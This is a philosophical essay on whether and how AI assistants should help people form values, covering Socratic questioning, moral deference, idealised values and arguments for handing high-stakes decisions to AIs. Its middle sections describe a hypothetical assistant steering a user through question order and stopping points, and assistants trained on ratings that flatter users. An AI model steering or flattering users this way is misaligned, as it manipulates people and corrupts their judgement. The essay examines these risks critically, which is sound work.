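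Giubilini and colleagues present the system as a theoretical proposal, and nobody has tested it. In one experiment they cite, language models that judged people's preferences from profiles were right more than 80% of the time when they reported high confidence. But predicting a preference is much easier than telling how much someone cares about her father. Giubilini and colleagues also worry that users might attend only to the parts of their character that a computer can measure. Lena's unease about hens, for example, would be hard to measure because it would leave hardly any trace in her email. Another of their worries is that an environmentalist who learned how far she fell short might give up on the cause altogether.

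### How an adviser becomes an authority

Landes and colleagues ask what makes people obey an adviser instead of thinking with its help. They start by distinguishing telling from showing. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her belief depends on his being reliable, or he can point at the window so she can see for herself. They use "authority machine" for an adviser that gives people advice to follow, and "inspiration machine" for one that gives them something to think about.

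People can learn from an inspiration machine even when it is wrong. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she really has made a mistake. Similarly, Lena can learn from an assistant's questions about filial duty even if the assistant doesn't understand it better than she does.

Landes and colleagues think an adviser that applies the user's own values invites obedience, even though it might seem unlikely to become an authority. People tend to consider their own moral values superior to other people's, so they will readily trust a machine that applies those values and seems reliable. They may also feel that they finished their moral thinking when they set it up. If the adviser doesn't explain how it got from their principles to its recommendation, they have little to check. And if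 they lose access to the adviser, they are no better at judging than they were before they used it.

Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic design and believe that its dialogue avoids this danger. That seems too optimistic, because they also point out that a question can be an assertion in disguise. A machine that asks a diner "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" has made its opinion clear. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions asks the user whether she is aware that her claim has no scientific basis, which is a judgement phrased as a question. A statement can also prompt reflection, as a question does. A diner who is told that steak is the right choice because she will enjoy it most might realise that enjoyment had been her only reason.

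Whether the user examines the output therefore matters more, and a designer can only partly control that. Sonja usually laughs off Rahij's remarks about her statistics, but if a colleague with training in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests, she would go and check. An assistant needs enough credibility for Lena to take its questions seriously, but not so much that she treats them as instructions.

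### Owning an answer to someone else's question

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, defends questioning more generally by arguing that a change of mind can be a person's own regardless of who prompted it. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks her about a person who looks at a broken watch showing noon when it happens to be noon. The person's belief about the time is true, and looking at a watch normally justifies such a belief, but most people deny that the person knows the time. Anyone who revises their definition of knowledge after considering this case has used their own judgment, whether they invented the case or read it in a book.

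Koralus contrasts philosophy with rhetoric, which changes people's minds for some practical purpose without regard for the truth. He thinks the recommendation systems behind social media and shopping sites have largely automated rhetoric, and he wants AI developers to automate philosophy instead.

He proposes the standard of "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. She doesn't have to consider them all. For example, if she has stocked her fridge with care, she can eat what she finds there, because thinking about her health or another trip to the shop wouldn't change her choice.

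Merely drawing someone's attention to something can lead them to a choice they wouldn't have made on reflection. Koralus describes ordering dinner through an app in a hurry and settling on fish and vegetables, which he would also have chosen after long reflection. If the app displays a banner showing what is most popular nearby, he may worry about missing out and order something else, even though the banner is accurate and leaves every option open.

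Koralus requires that both the questioner and the person being questioned seek the truth and share a sense of which questions matter. He compares the questioner to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the main questions in an area but doesn't try to convert the student. The student may never find out what the tutor thinks, and they can both do their work well and still disagree. Koralus accepts that the tutor's view will influence which questions come up.

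Deciding which questions are appropriate is harder in Lena's case. Koralus says people having a lovely dinner with friends need not ask whether there are even lovelier friends at another table. But anyone who says Lena need not ask about hens when she orders lunch has already taken a position on how much hens matter. Koralus would leave such matters to communities of inquirers, whose sense of what to ask develops over time, and would let users decide which communities to draw on. But poultry farmers and animal-rights campaigners would give Lena very different questions to ask, so her choice of community would partly determine her answer.

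His account also concerns judgements more than feelings, and on Callard's view a judgement that hens matter falls short of valuing them.

### Where questions begin to steer

In an invented exchange, Lena tells her assistant that she has a week to decide about a promotion. It asks what she would most regret about going, and she says not being there if her father had a fall. It asks how often she sees him now and how often she would see him from four hours away. She says most Sundays now, and perhaps once a month if she moved. Then it asks how she would feel if something happened to him in a week when she wasn't there. Lena says that this puts things in perspective and that she will turn the job down. The assistant says it sounds like a considered decision and offers to draft the email.

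All of these questions are relevant, and none says anything false. But the assistant could have started by asking what the new job would let her do that she can't do now. It could then have asked whether her father had ever said he wanted her nearby, and whether she might come to resent him if she stayed. After those questions, she might well have accepted the promotion and let the assistant draft a different email.

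The assistant influenced Lena partly by what it left out. It never asked what her father wanted or who else could look in on him, and it stopped asking questions as soon as she decided to stay. The order of its questions mattered too, because once she had pictured him on the kitchen floor, anything she said about the job would have sounded selfish.

By choosing when to stop asking questions, an assistant can strongly influence a person's decision even if every question is fair. Suppose Lena is so torn that after each round of questions she is equally likely to say "stay" or "go", whatever she said before. The assistant stops the first time she says "stay" but starts another round whenever she says "go", up to a maximum of four. She will go only if she says "go" in all four rounds, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, so she will stay about 94% of the time. Real people are more consistent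 than this, which would make the effect smaller, but people who seek help with a hard choice are often close to evenly divided.

A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may unintentionally produce one that stops questioning a user once she sounds satisfied. She may sound satisfied at the first answer that relieves her.

Lena could partly protect herself by deciding in advance how long the conversation will last, asking which questions the assistant left out, or starting again the next day from the opposite position. A designer could have the assistant press her equally hard whichever way she leaned. These measures would make it harder for the assistant to lead her to one answer, but the questioning still wouldn't be neutral, because any finite list of questions leaves something out.

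A pattern across many users would still be difficult to notice. Koralus points out that when a system influences each person differently, people have no shared experience to complain about. If an assistant had steered ten thousand people into staying near their parents, each would remember one sensible conversation. Only someone who could compare the conversations would see that nearly all of them reached the same conclusion.

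### Safeguards for judgement and values

Buijsman and colleagues mostly discuss people who use AI to support skilled decisions, such as doctors and drivers. Autonomy requires competence and authenticity, which in such a field take the form of skilled competence (making informed judgements) and authentic value formation (developing one's own values for that field). They think a change of values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

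One of their safeguards is a warning when the system is likely to be wrong. They describe software that estimates whether a patient might be addicted to opioids, partly from records of painkiller purchases, some of which may have been for a pet. A separate check could flag prescriptions from vets. Such warnings would be harder to build for Lena, because there is no agreed answer about what she owes her father. But an assistant could at least remind her that its only information about him is what she has typed.

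Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people and machines separate jobs, since people tend to lose concentration and skill when their main task is to correct a machine. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, and patients went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected cancer better than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist still got practice reading scans. Lena could do something similar by writing down what she thinks matters before she opens the app. Where separate jobs are impossible, they suggest regular practice without the AI, as pilots practice flying without automation.

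To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make a person stop and think. Before offering to draft the email, Lena's assistant could show her that she had put her career first in March and ask what had changed. They also want systems to adapt to users' values, so that users don't drift towards the system's. This is hard to reconcile with what Landes and colleagues say about obedience. An assistant that shared Lena's outlook would be less likely to change it without her noticing, but she might also be less inclined to question its advice. Buijsman and colleagues say that both the warnings and the friction need more testing.

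### Losing the skill, and having a mentor

Leuenberger's *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'* raises an objection that good design may not fully answer. Like existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, she holds that people partly choose who they are rather than simply discovering it. Choosing well is a skill, and people who always use an AI to find their music, career or political candidate may lose it. They may also miss out on useful mistakes, such as moving to a city that makes them unhappy, which might push them to take up a new hobby.

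Leuenberger's objection is mainly to systems that tell people who they are and what to do, so it applies less strongly to an assistant that leaves the choice to Lena. But thinking of the right question is also part of the skill. If the assistant always asks the questions, Lena may get very good at answering them but lose the habit of asking her own. Even if Koralus is right that she owns each change of mind, she could become less able to change her mind without help.

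The natural reply is that people have always had this kind of help. Socrates questioned anyone who would stop to talk, and Callard's learners rely on their teachers for years. If a mentor's questions don't stunt Lena, it is hard to see why the same questions from an AI would.

Part of the answer is that Lena can assess a mentor. Leuenberger imagines a friend who says you should go on a date with his cousin. You can consider whether he is drunk, whether he knows you both well, and whether he only wants to get rid of a boring cousin for the evening. You can also ask him what he thinks you and the cousin have in common. An AI system's competence and its developers' intentions are much harder to judge, even if the system gives reasons for its suggestions.

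Buijsman and colleagues note that patients depend on their therapists to some extent, but that therapists have a duty to help them recover their autonomy. Mental health chatbots have no such duty and offer company at any hour. Some users of the companion app Replika reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it. A mentor is often busy, asleep or on holiday, so Lena has to manage alone for a while.

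These differences aren't fixed. Some gurus cultivate dependence, and some therapists keep patients longer than they should. A company could build an assistant that gradually did less, asking Lena to suggest the questions herself and adding only those she missed. But the company might have little commercial reason to do this if it earned more when she used the assistant more. Lena could check whether she was becoming dependent by going without the assistant for a month each year and working through a difficult choice alone or with her father. If she found this harder every year, the assistant would be replacing her skill, even if its questions were good.

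## Believing an AI about what matters

Suppose Lena is tired of answering questions and asks her assistant for a verdict. It replies that her parents should matter more than her career, and she believes it. This is deference: adopting a view about what is right or valuable because someone else says so, without understanding the reasons. People defer to doctors about drugs and to strangers about the way to the station, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Philosophers disagree about whether deferring on moral questions is equally acceptable.

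### Taking someone's word

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath describes a man who has looked at all the evidence about factory farming and thinks eating meat is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her and gives it up. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says his wife told him meat was wrong. His explanation sounds odd, though it would sound normal for him to say he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

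McGrath calls this pure moral deference, because the wife has no facts that her husband lacks. Students who write down their history professor's opinion of which Nazi was the worst are doing something more ordinary, trusting his knowledge of what each man did. McGrath also sees nothing strange in deferring when you are exhausted or have a stake in the matter. She mentions Montaigne's advice that people in a quarrel grab a passing stranger and ask who is being unfair.

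Lena defers to her assistant about both facts and values. It may know much more than she does about how quickly people with her father's illness decline, and she can reasonably believe it about that. She defers in McGrath's pure sense only when she also believes it about how much his decline should matter to her.

### What Hills thinks is lost

Since *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills has defended the best-known objection to pure deference. She accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting someone, but thinks they miss out on moral understanding, a grasp of why a moral claim is true. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she breaks this grasp down into six abilities.

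Suppose Lena ought to stay near her father because he is frail and has nobody else. If she understands this, she can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reason, and the reason from the conclusion. She can also do the same in a similar case, such as a frail aunt with three children living nearby. She has to practise to gain these abilities, because nobody can give them to her by stating the conclusion, just as nobody can teach her to swim by describing it.

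Understanding helps people judge new cases, but Hills also thinks it affects the worth of what they do. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, so Hills denies that his action has moral worth. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass".

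The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that if a doctor tells me to take a medicine, the advice gives me a good reason to take it, so I can do the right thing for the right reason without knowing any pharmacology. Hills replies that Markovits overlooks a difference, since I am responding to the doctor while the doctor is responding to facts about the medicine.

Doubts about other people's reliability don't fully explain the reluctance to defer. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) imagines someone telling you that a 1% rise in sales tax will bring in a certain amount of money. If she knows about tax, you should believe her. If she says the rise would be morally wrong, you will probably ask why. You might ask even if you thought her an excellent judge, because whether the rise is wrong seems like something you should decide for yourself.

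Hills doesn't think everyone should always do so. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing its subtler forms. When the women he knows call someone sexist and he can't see why, he should probably believe them. Hills compares people like Peter to someone who can't stop after one glass of wine and so shouldn't try to copy a moderate drinker.

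It also isn't clear that refusing to defer would help anyone understand more. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony provides knowledge at best, but denies that this is a reason to disregard reliable testimony. A student who has looked up the answer at the back of a textbook can still work through the problem, and Lena could believe that she ought to stay and then try to see why. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that a more cooperative kind of testimony can even pass on understanding. An AI could be good at this, since it will explain itself as often as she likes. She might learn to repeat its explanation without grasping it, but she could test her understanding by deciding what she owes her aunt before asking the AI.

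Robert Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) treats deference as less than ideal because of concerns about character, though Howell allows that avoiding wrongdoing might almost always matter more. Hills explains that for Howell, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who gives to the needy because a friend told him it was right may feel nothing for them. Hills answers that people who see for themselves that something is right may not care much about it either, and that believing a friend could be a first step towards caring.

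Howell's point matters more for value formation than for single decisions. If Callard is right about valuing, even deference that works perfectly gives Lena only a true belief about what to value.

### Experts and the risk of doing wrong

McGrath has fewer objections to deference in principle. She thinks that moral questions have objectively correct answers and that people can learn them by trusting others. But this creates a puzzle, which she developed in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them, and the rest of us should defer to those people as we do to physicists. McGrath would believe a physicist who told her that there is no such thing as "up". But we would find it strange if a student fell asleep in a lecture by Peter Singer, woke to hear that we owe distant strangers as much as our own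 children, and wrote this down as something he had learned.

One explanation for the strangeness is that ethics has no facts to learn. McGrath thinks we can explain it without giving up moral facts. According to Pierson and Gibert, she sees a special difficulty in identifying moral experts. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking outside the next day, but Lena could check a moral adviser's verdicts only by judging them herself. If she could do that reliably, she would have less need of an adviser.

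Davia and Palmira suggest in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. For example, if two people were standing at the same window, it would be odd for one to ask the other whether it was raining. On this account, deferring to an AI should seem less odd if people had good reason to think it judged better than they did.

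Experts are hard to find, but that doesn't mean Lena should trust herself instead. She can't check her own record any better than her assistant's. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, worries that McGrath's arguments leave him unable to regard his own moral judgement as more credible than other people's.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. This duty can require them to defer to someone who is more likely to be right. Lena might feel more independent if she made up her own mind about chicken, but if she got it wrong, her choice could still harm chickens.

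Enoch agrees that moral deference seems "fishy" and connects this to our emotions. A good son visits his father because he cares about this particular man, who is lonely. A son who visits because he wants to do whatever is right, and has heard that visiting is right, seems colder. But Enoch thinks the second son may still be acting as he should, and sometimes admirably.

### The case for deferring to AI

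In late 2024, a post on X described high-school "Claude Boys" who carried the AI Claude everywhere and constantly asked it what to do. The post was a joke, but hundreds of people online began to act like Claude Boys. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* uses them to introduce four serious arguments for deferring to AI, which it then rejects.

According to the argument from scale, people care more about one victim they can picture than about thousands they can't, and they neglect the future. Lena can picture her father alone in his kitchen but not ten thousand hens. An AI that gave all these interests their proper weight would correct a serious bias in her, and the correction would matter more when more lives were at stake.

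The argument from moral confusion is that human intuitions evolved for life in small groups and are unreliable guides to a complex technological society. The philosopher Will MacAskill says we should act as if we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like". If an AI could work this out better than we can, refusing its help would seem more negligent than humble.

The remaining two arguments concern coordination and self-control. Individual choices have failed to solve problems such as climate change, and an AI could guide people towards choices that work together, as Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign could. People also eat too much and choose the wrong partners. If those who followed an AI's advice were healthier and more satisfied, insisting that people choose for themselves would seem to put the act of choosing above their welfare.

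These last two arguments don't require anyone to believe an AI about what matters. Lena could let an AI plan her meals because she already values her health, and a country could let one schedule its power stations because it already wants to reduce emissions. The arguments from scale and moral confusion, however, imply that her values themselves are probably mistaken.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) makes a similar case for public decisions. It is a guest post by a pseudonymous blogger for the research organisation Forethought. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, reason better and act faster. It adds Mill's point that people have so often been wrong about morality that we probably are too.

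Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to change their values in response to argument, because AIs that preserved present values would repeat our mistakes on a far larger scale. The post divides possible futures into three kinds, in which people or AIs pursue the right values, a reasonable compromise between moral theories, or no moral aim in particular. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would be worth less than 10% as much as the best future, and the unguided future less than 10% as much as the compromise. The unguided future would then be worth less than 1% as much as the best one.

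Bentham's Bulldog disputes the view that it is safer for AIs to advise and for humans to decide. The argument is that people often ignore moral advice even when they believe it, as many do when they conclude that they shouldn't eat meat but keep eating it. They would be especially likely to reject an AI's advice where they were most badly mistaken. Letting them decide would be like giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which would not improve Carlsen's play.

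The post doesn't recommend handing over power to AIs yet. They would first need to show that they had no hidden aims, did philosophy well, stayed open to changing their values, and had coherent preferences. They would also need to be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and have a good record on less important ones, such as running a company. If the handover came early, humans should have a legal way to take power back.

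### Replies to the case

The Cosmos Institute's main reply, which is close to Leuenberger's objection, is that people have to work out a good life for themselves, partly by making mistakes. The institute's *The Artificial Spectator* supports this with Adam Smith's idea that people judge their conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They get better at this with practice. If Lena asked an AI what to think instead, she would lose that practice and might end up only able to receive moral judgements, not make her own.

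The essayist, who has two young children, happily asks an AI why the ocean is salty. But when a child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the essayist thinks a parent should answer, however clumsily, because parent and child both learn from the attempt.

This is a good reason not to let an AI do all of a child's moral thinking, or all of Lena's. It is a weaker reason for her to reject good advice on one question, especially when someone else would suffer from her mistake. The Cosmos Institute says that the freedom to choose badly is part of what makes choice meaningful. Lena would bear most of the harm from choosing the wrong city, but hens would suffer if she were wrong about them.

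Two of the institute's objections are about the logic of the case. First, if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, we can't be confident that an AI should maximise expected value, the probability-weighted total that decision theory uses. Second, if an AI shapes what people want, their satisfaction with its choices is little evidence that it chose well. The first objection is weaker against Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs to be free to question any such rule.

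People who question an AI's claims about values may not question them well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has raised this problem in online discussions for several years, doubts that anyone knows a sound method for settling questions of value. Every philosophical argument can be answered, and so can every reply, so the number of arguments to consider grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions, and they rely heavily on intuition to choose which lines of argument to pursue.

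Dai suspects that AI will be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming. Developers train AI most successfully when they have a lot of data or can check results quickly and easily, and philosophy seldom allows either. An AI might therefore become much better at inventing persuasive arguments than at finding correct ones. It could also produce more arguments than people have time to read, which would tempt them to let it draw the conclusions too.

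Dai thinks most people also lack a good way of reflecting on their values. He would rather pause AI development and use the time to work on the problem. An opponent could say that an AI doesn't need a perfect method if it does better than the politicians and voters who now decide. That is fair, but we would still need a way to tell whether it does. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans, but if Dai is right, the philosophers might be judging how persuasive the AIs are instead of how good their philosophy is.

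### Sixty per cent against eighty

Suppose Lena faces 100 yes-or-no questions about what matters and would answer 60 correctly, while her assistant would answer 80 correctly. If she always defers to it, she makes 20 mistakes instead of 40.

She also can't improve on this by overruling the assistant whenever she disagrees. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 44 questions. The assistant will be right on 32 of these (0.8 × 0.4 × 100) and she on 12 (0.2 × 0.6 × 100). Unless she can tell which 12, she does best to defer every time. If each mistake would wrong somebody, Enoch's argument for deferring looks strong.

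But Lena has to know that the assistant is the better judge, and she has no correct answers to check it against. She might test it on questions she has already considered and count how often it agrees with her. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, an adviser that is right with probability *a* will agree with her with probability 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*). A copy of Lena would agree every time because it would share all her mistakes.

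| Adviser | How often it is right | How often it agrees with Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 60% |
| Her assistant | 80% | 56% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of Lena | 60% | 100% |

The test is nearly useless because Lena would need several hundred questions to tell her assistant from a coin flip with any confidence, and because an adviser that repeated her own views would score best. An assistant rewarded in training for pleasing her could therefore seem wiser than one with perfect judgment.

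She could use only questions with obvious answers, such as whether torturing children is wrong, but the assistant might get all of those right and still do badly on hard ones. She could also check its facts, or describe the same situation from her father's side and see whether the verdict changed. These are better tests, but they require her to examine the assistant's reasons, and then she is no longer simply taking its word.

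Lena could also look at what happened to people who followed the AI's advice. If most of those who moved away from ailing parents later wished they hadn't, that is some evidence against the advice. This works less well for advice about what to care about, because the advice may also have changed the standards people use to judge how things turned out.

Deference also becomes riskier when many people consult the same AI. Suppose ten million people each answer correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a typical question, about four million of them are wrong, and the other six million can argue with them. If they all defer to one AI that is right 80% of the time, each person is wrong half as often, but on 20 questions out of 100 all ten million are wrong and nobody is left to point it out. The Cosmos Institute similarly warns that a society becomes fragile if too many people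 follow a single decision rule.

Voting makes the comparison even less favourable to the AI. If 101 people were each right 60% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But real people copy their neighbours and grow up with the same prejudices, and whole societies have accepted slavery, so real majorities are less reliable than this calculation suggests.

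Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing power to AIs from several companies only if they agree, mainly to stop any one company from imposing its values. Agreement could also reduce errors. If three AIs were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would all agree on 52% of yes-or-no questions and be right on about 98% of those. If they had learned from much the same text and made the same mistakes, the answers they agreed on would be right only 80% of the time.

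### Values made by commitment

All these percentages depend on the questions having right answers. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices don't have one. Tech Policy Press illustrates her view with a person choosing between working as an accountant, which offers more financial security, and as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. Neither career seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

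According to Chang, someone facing options on a par can make one of them right for her by committing to it. If she commits to music, artistic pleasure gives her a reason it did not give her before. Until she commits, there is no right answer for an AI to find, however much it knows.

Lena's choice between the promotion and her father may be like this. An extra $500 a year probably wouldn't settle it, so the two options don't seem equal. But the test doesn't prove that they are on a par. If she had to choose between two sealed envelopes of cash and someone added $5 to one, she still wouldn't know which to take, even though one might contain more money. Perhaps one of her options is also better, and she doesn't know enough to see it.

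An AI could help her find out which situation she is in. It might tell her that her father's illness usually progresses slowly, or that people in the new job rarely get weekends off, and this might show that one option is clearly better. If no such fact made a difference, an honest assistant would tell her that it had no verdict to give. If it said that her parents mattered more, she would wrongly believe that this was a fact she had discovered rather than a decision.

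Lena could still follow the AI's suggestion. If a friend said "stay, and see how it feels" and she committed herself to staying, the commitment would be hers, and it isn't obvious why the same words from an AI would change that. She would go wrong only if she thought the suggestion meant she no longer had to commit herself.

Commitment can't settle everything, though. Lena can decide to be someone who puts family before work, but she can't change whether a hen's pain matters by committing herself to eating chicken. Her father's case falls in between, because she can partly decide how central he is to her life, but not whether it is permissible to abandon him when he is ill. So the accuracy argument applies best to what she owes others, and may not apply at all to some of the values that shape her own life.

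### Laws and personal concerns

Bentham's Bulldog is writing about public decisions, and deferring to AI on those doesn't require people to change what they care about. If parliament banned cages on an AI's recommendation, Lena could still be indifferent to hens. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a bargain in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. People could accept that bargain without adopting any of the AIs' values.

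A parliament also has safeguards that Lena lacks. It can publish the AI's reasons, hear objections from farmers, compare several systems and repeal the law if it goes badly. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, but voters can judge representatives partly because they have opinions of their own. If they had learned what to care about from the same AI that advised the government, they would see no reason to take power back, so a legal right to do so would protect them very little.

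Lena can make a similar separation by giving up chicken provisionally before she settles her values. If she has reason to think her assistant is a better judge of what she owes to animals, she could stop eating chicken on its word, much as Peter believes the women he knows. Hills would consider that less than ideal, but Lena could still go to the hen rescue on Saturdays and find out whether she cares about hens.

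## Letting an AI work out what a person would come to value

When Lena believes her assistant's verdict about what matters, she has to trust that it judges values better than she does, and she has no good way to check. The assistant could more modestly predict only what Lena herself would come to care about if she knew more and thought for longer. For example, it might predict that after years of reflection she would care a great deal about hens. That would be a claim about her psychology, and she might find it easier to accept guidance from a wiser version of herself than from a machine. Philosophers use the term idealised values for what a person would value if she were better informed, clearer in thought and more reflective.

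### The ideal adviser

In *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), the philosopher Peter Railton observes that people often want things out of ignorance or confusion and later wish they had never sought them. What people happen to want therefore can't settle what is good for them. In a 1986 essay reprinted there, he proposes asking an idealized version of the person. This version, A+, is the actual person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. Railton asks A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual situation (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007).

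This roundabout wording avoids what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. A fully informed Lena would have no reason to spend a Saturday finding out what hens are like, because she would already know. If we asked what she wanted for herself, we might wrongly conclude that the real Lena has no reason to go either. Railton asks what the informed Lena would want for the Lena who is still ignorant, and she could sensibly reply that Lena should go.

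Railton describes what is good for a person, which he separates from what is morally right. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that Railton thinks a person's good consists of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Lena could therefore be wrong about her own good, just as she could about her blood pressure.

A more ambitious view, which Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*, covers everything a person should value. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The ideal Lena's caring about hens would make them matter relative to her, rather than reveal that they had mattered all along.

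This view allows people to be mistaken about their values without assuming that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot without consciousness. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she learned it came from a wish to impress a friend. Alfred has made a simple factual mistake, but Betty's case is harder because somebody has to decide whether her wish to impress her friend discredits her passion.

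### What Yudkowsky proposed

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He wanted to know what goal to give an AI far more capable than people, and he didn't trust programmers to write down the right moral principles. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the danger with ancient Greeks who tell such an AI to promote glorious deaths in battle.

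Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B. To work out a person's volition on harder questions, the AI would start with information about him, perhaps a complete readout of his brain or an approximate model of his mind. It would add what it knew about the world and estimate how his wishes would change if he knew more and thought faster.

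The AI would also ask what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished to be. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI would estimate what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", because people form their views by talking to one another.

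Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust the extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might find a long-distance extrapolation incomprehensible.

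The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Where the result depended on decisions people had not yet made, the AI would leave their options open and wait. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

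Yudkowsky also suggested that steering humanity towards a particular future should require more agreement than steering it away from one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay he became less sure that such rules belonged in the initial design, because they might make the design too hard to revise.

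He wanted people to keep directing their own future. He guessed that they would want CEV to provide emergency first aid and not "do humanity's work on our behalf". It might set a few background rules that everyone could understand, and people could take over by voting directly once they were wise enough. He denied that CEV would have moral authority, and thought that people who disagreed with it had no duty to change their minds. A system that planned Lena's groceries around her future values would interfere in her life much more than the CEV he described.

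### Why an ideal self should have authority

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) applies a version of an old puzzle from Plato to Railton's adviser. Is staying near her father good for Lena because the ideal Lena would choose it, or would the ideal Lena choose it because it is good? If she would choose it because it is good, she is only a reliable guide, and we still need to know what makes it good. If her choice makes it good, we need to know why the ideal Lena's choice counts and the real Lena's doesn't.

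David Enoch presses this second problem in *Why idealize?* (2005). We usually improve the conditions for a judgement because we want it to match some independent fact. For example, we charge a watch's battery so that it shows the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right, and we would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, if Lena's attitudes create value, it is unclear why better-informed attitudes would do so any better than her present ones.

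A defender could point to colours. Perhaps a jumper is red because of how it looks to people, yet we still judge its colour in daylight and not under a disco light. This shows that we can idealise responses even when they don't track an independent fact. But people largely agree on what counts as good lighting, but not on the right conditions for deciding whether to care about hens. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, noting that philosophers who base moral facts on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count.

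Arbital offers a different defence by comparing morality to counting. Miscounting the apples on a table doesn't change how many there are. On this view, Lena's moral thinking is also an error-prone attempt at a calculation with a right answer, though a much more complicated one. Her present mind determines which calculation it is, and more knowledge and time would help her get it right. This would answer Enoch, but only if her mind does determine a single calculation.

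### Which ideal self to ask

Carlsmith doubts that we can test a method of idealisation, which works out what a person would come to value, by asking whether it preserved that person's values. He imagines a robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is written in a known place in its program. Its builders could make it more intelligent and check that the goal was still there. People seem to have no such place. They have a tangle of desires, principles and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into coherent values. On this theory, a person's values are whatever the method produces, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

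Some methods, such as brainwashing, are clearly unacceptable even though they could give a person a coherent set of values. Even a more neutral-sounding method, such as giving her full information, would produce a being who hardly resembled her. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines computing something that Joe can't understand. Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

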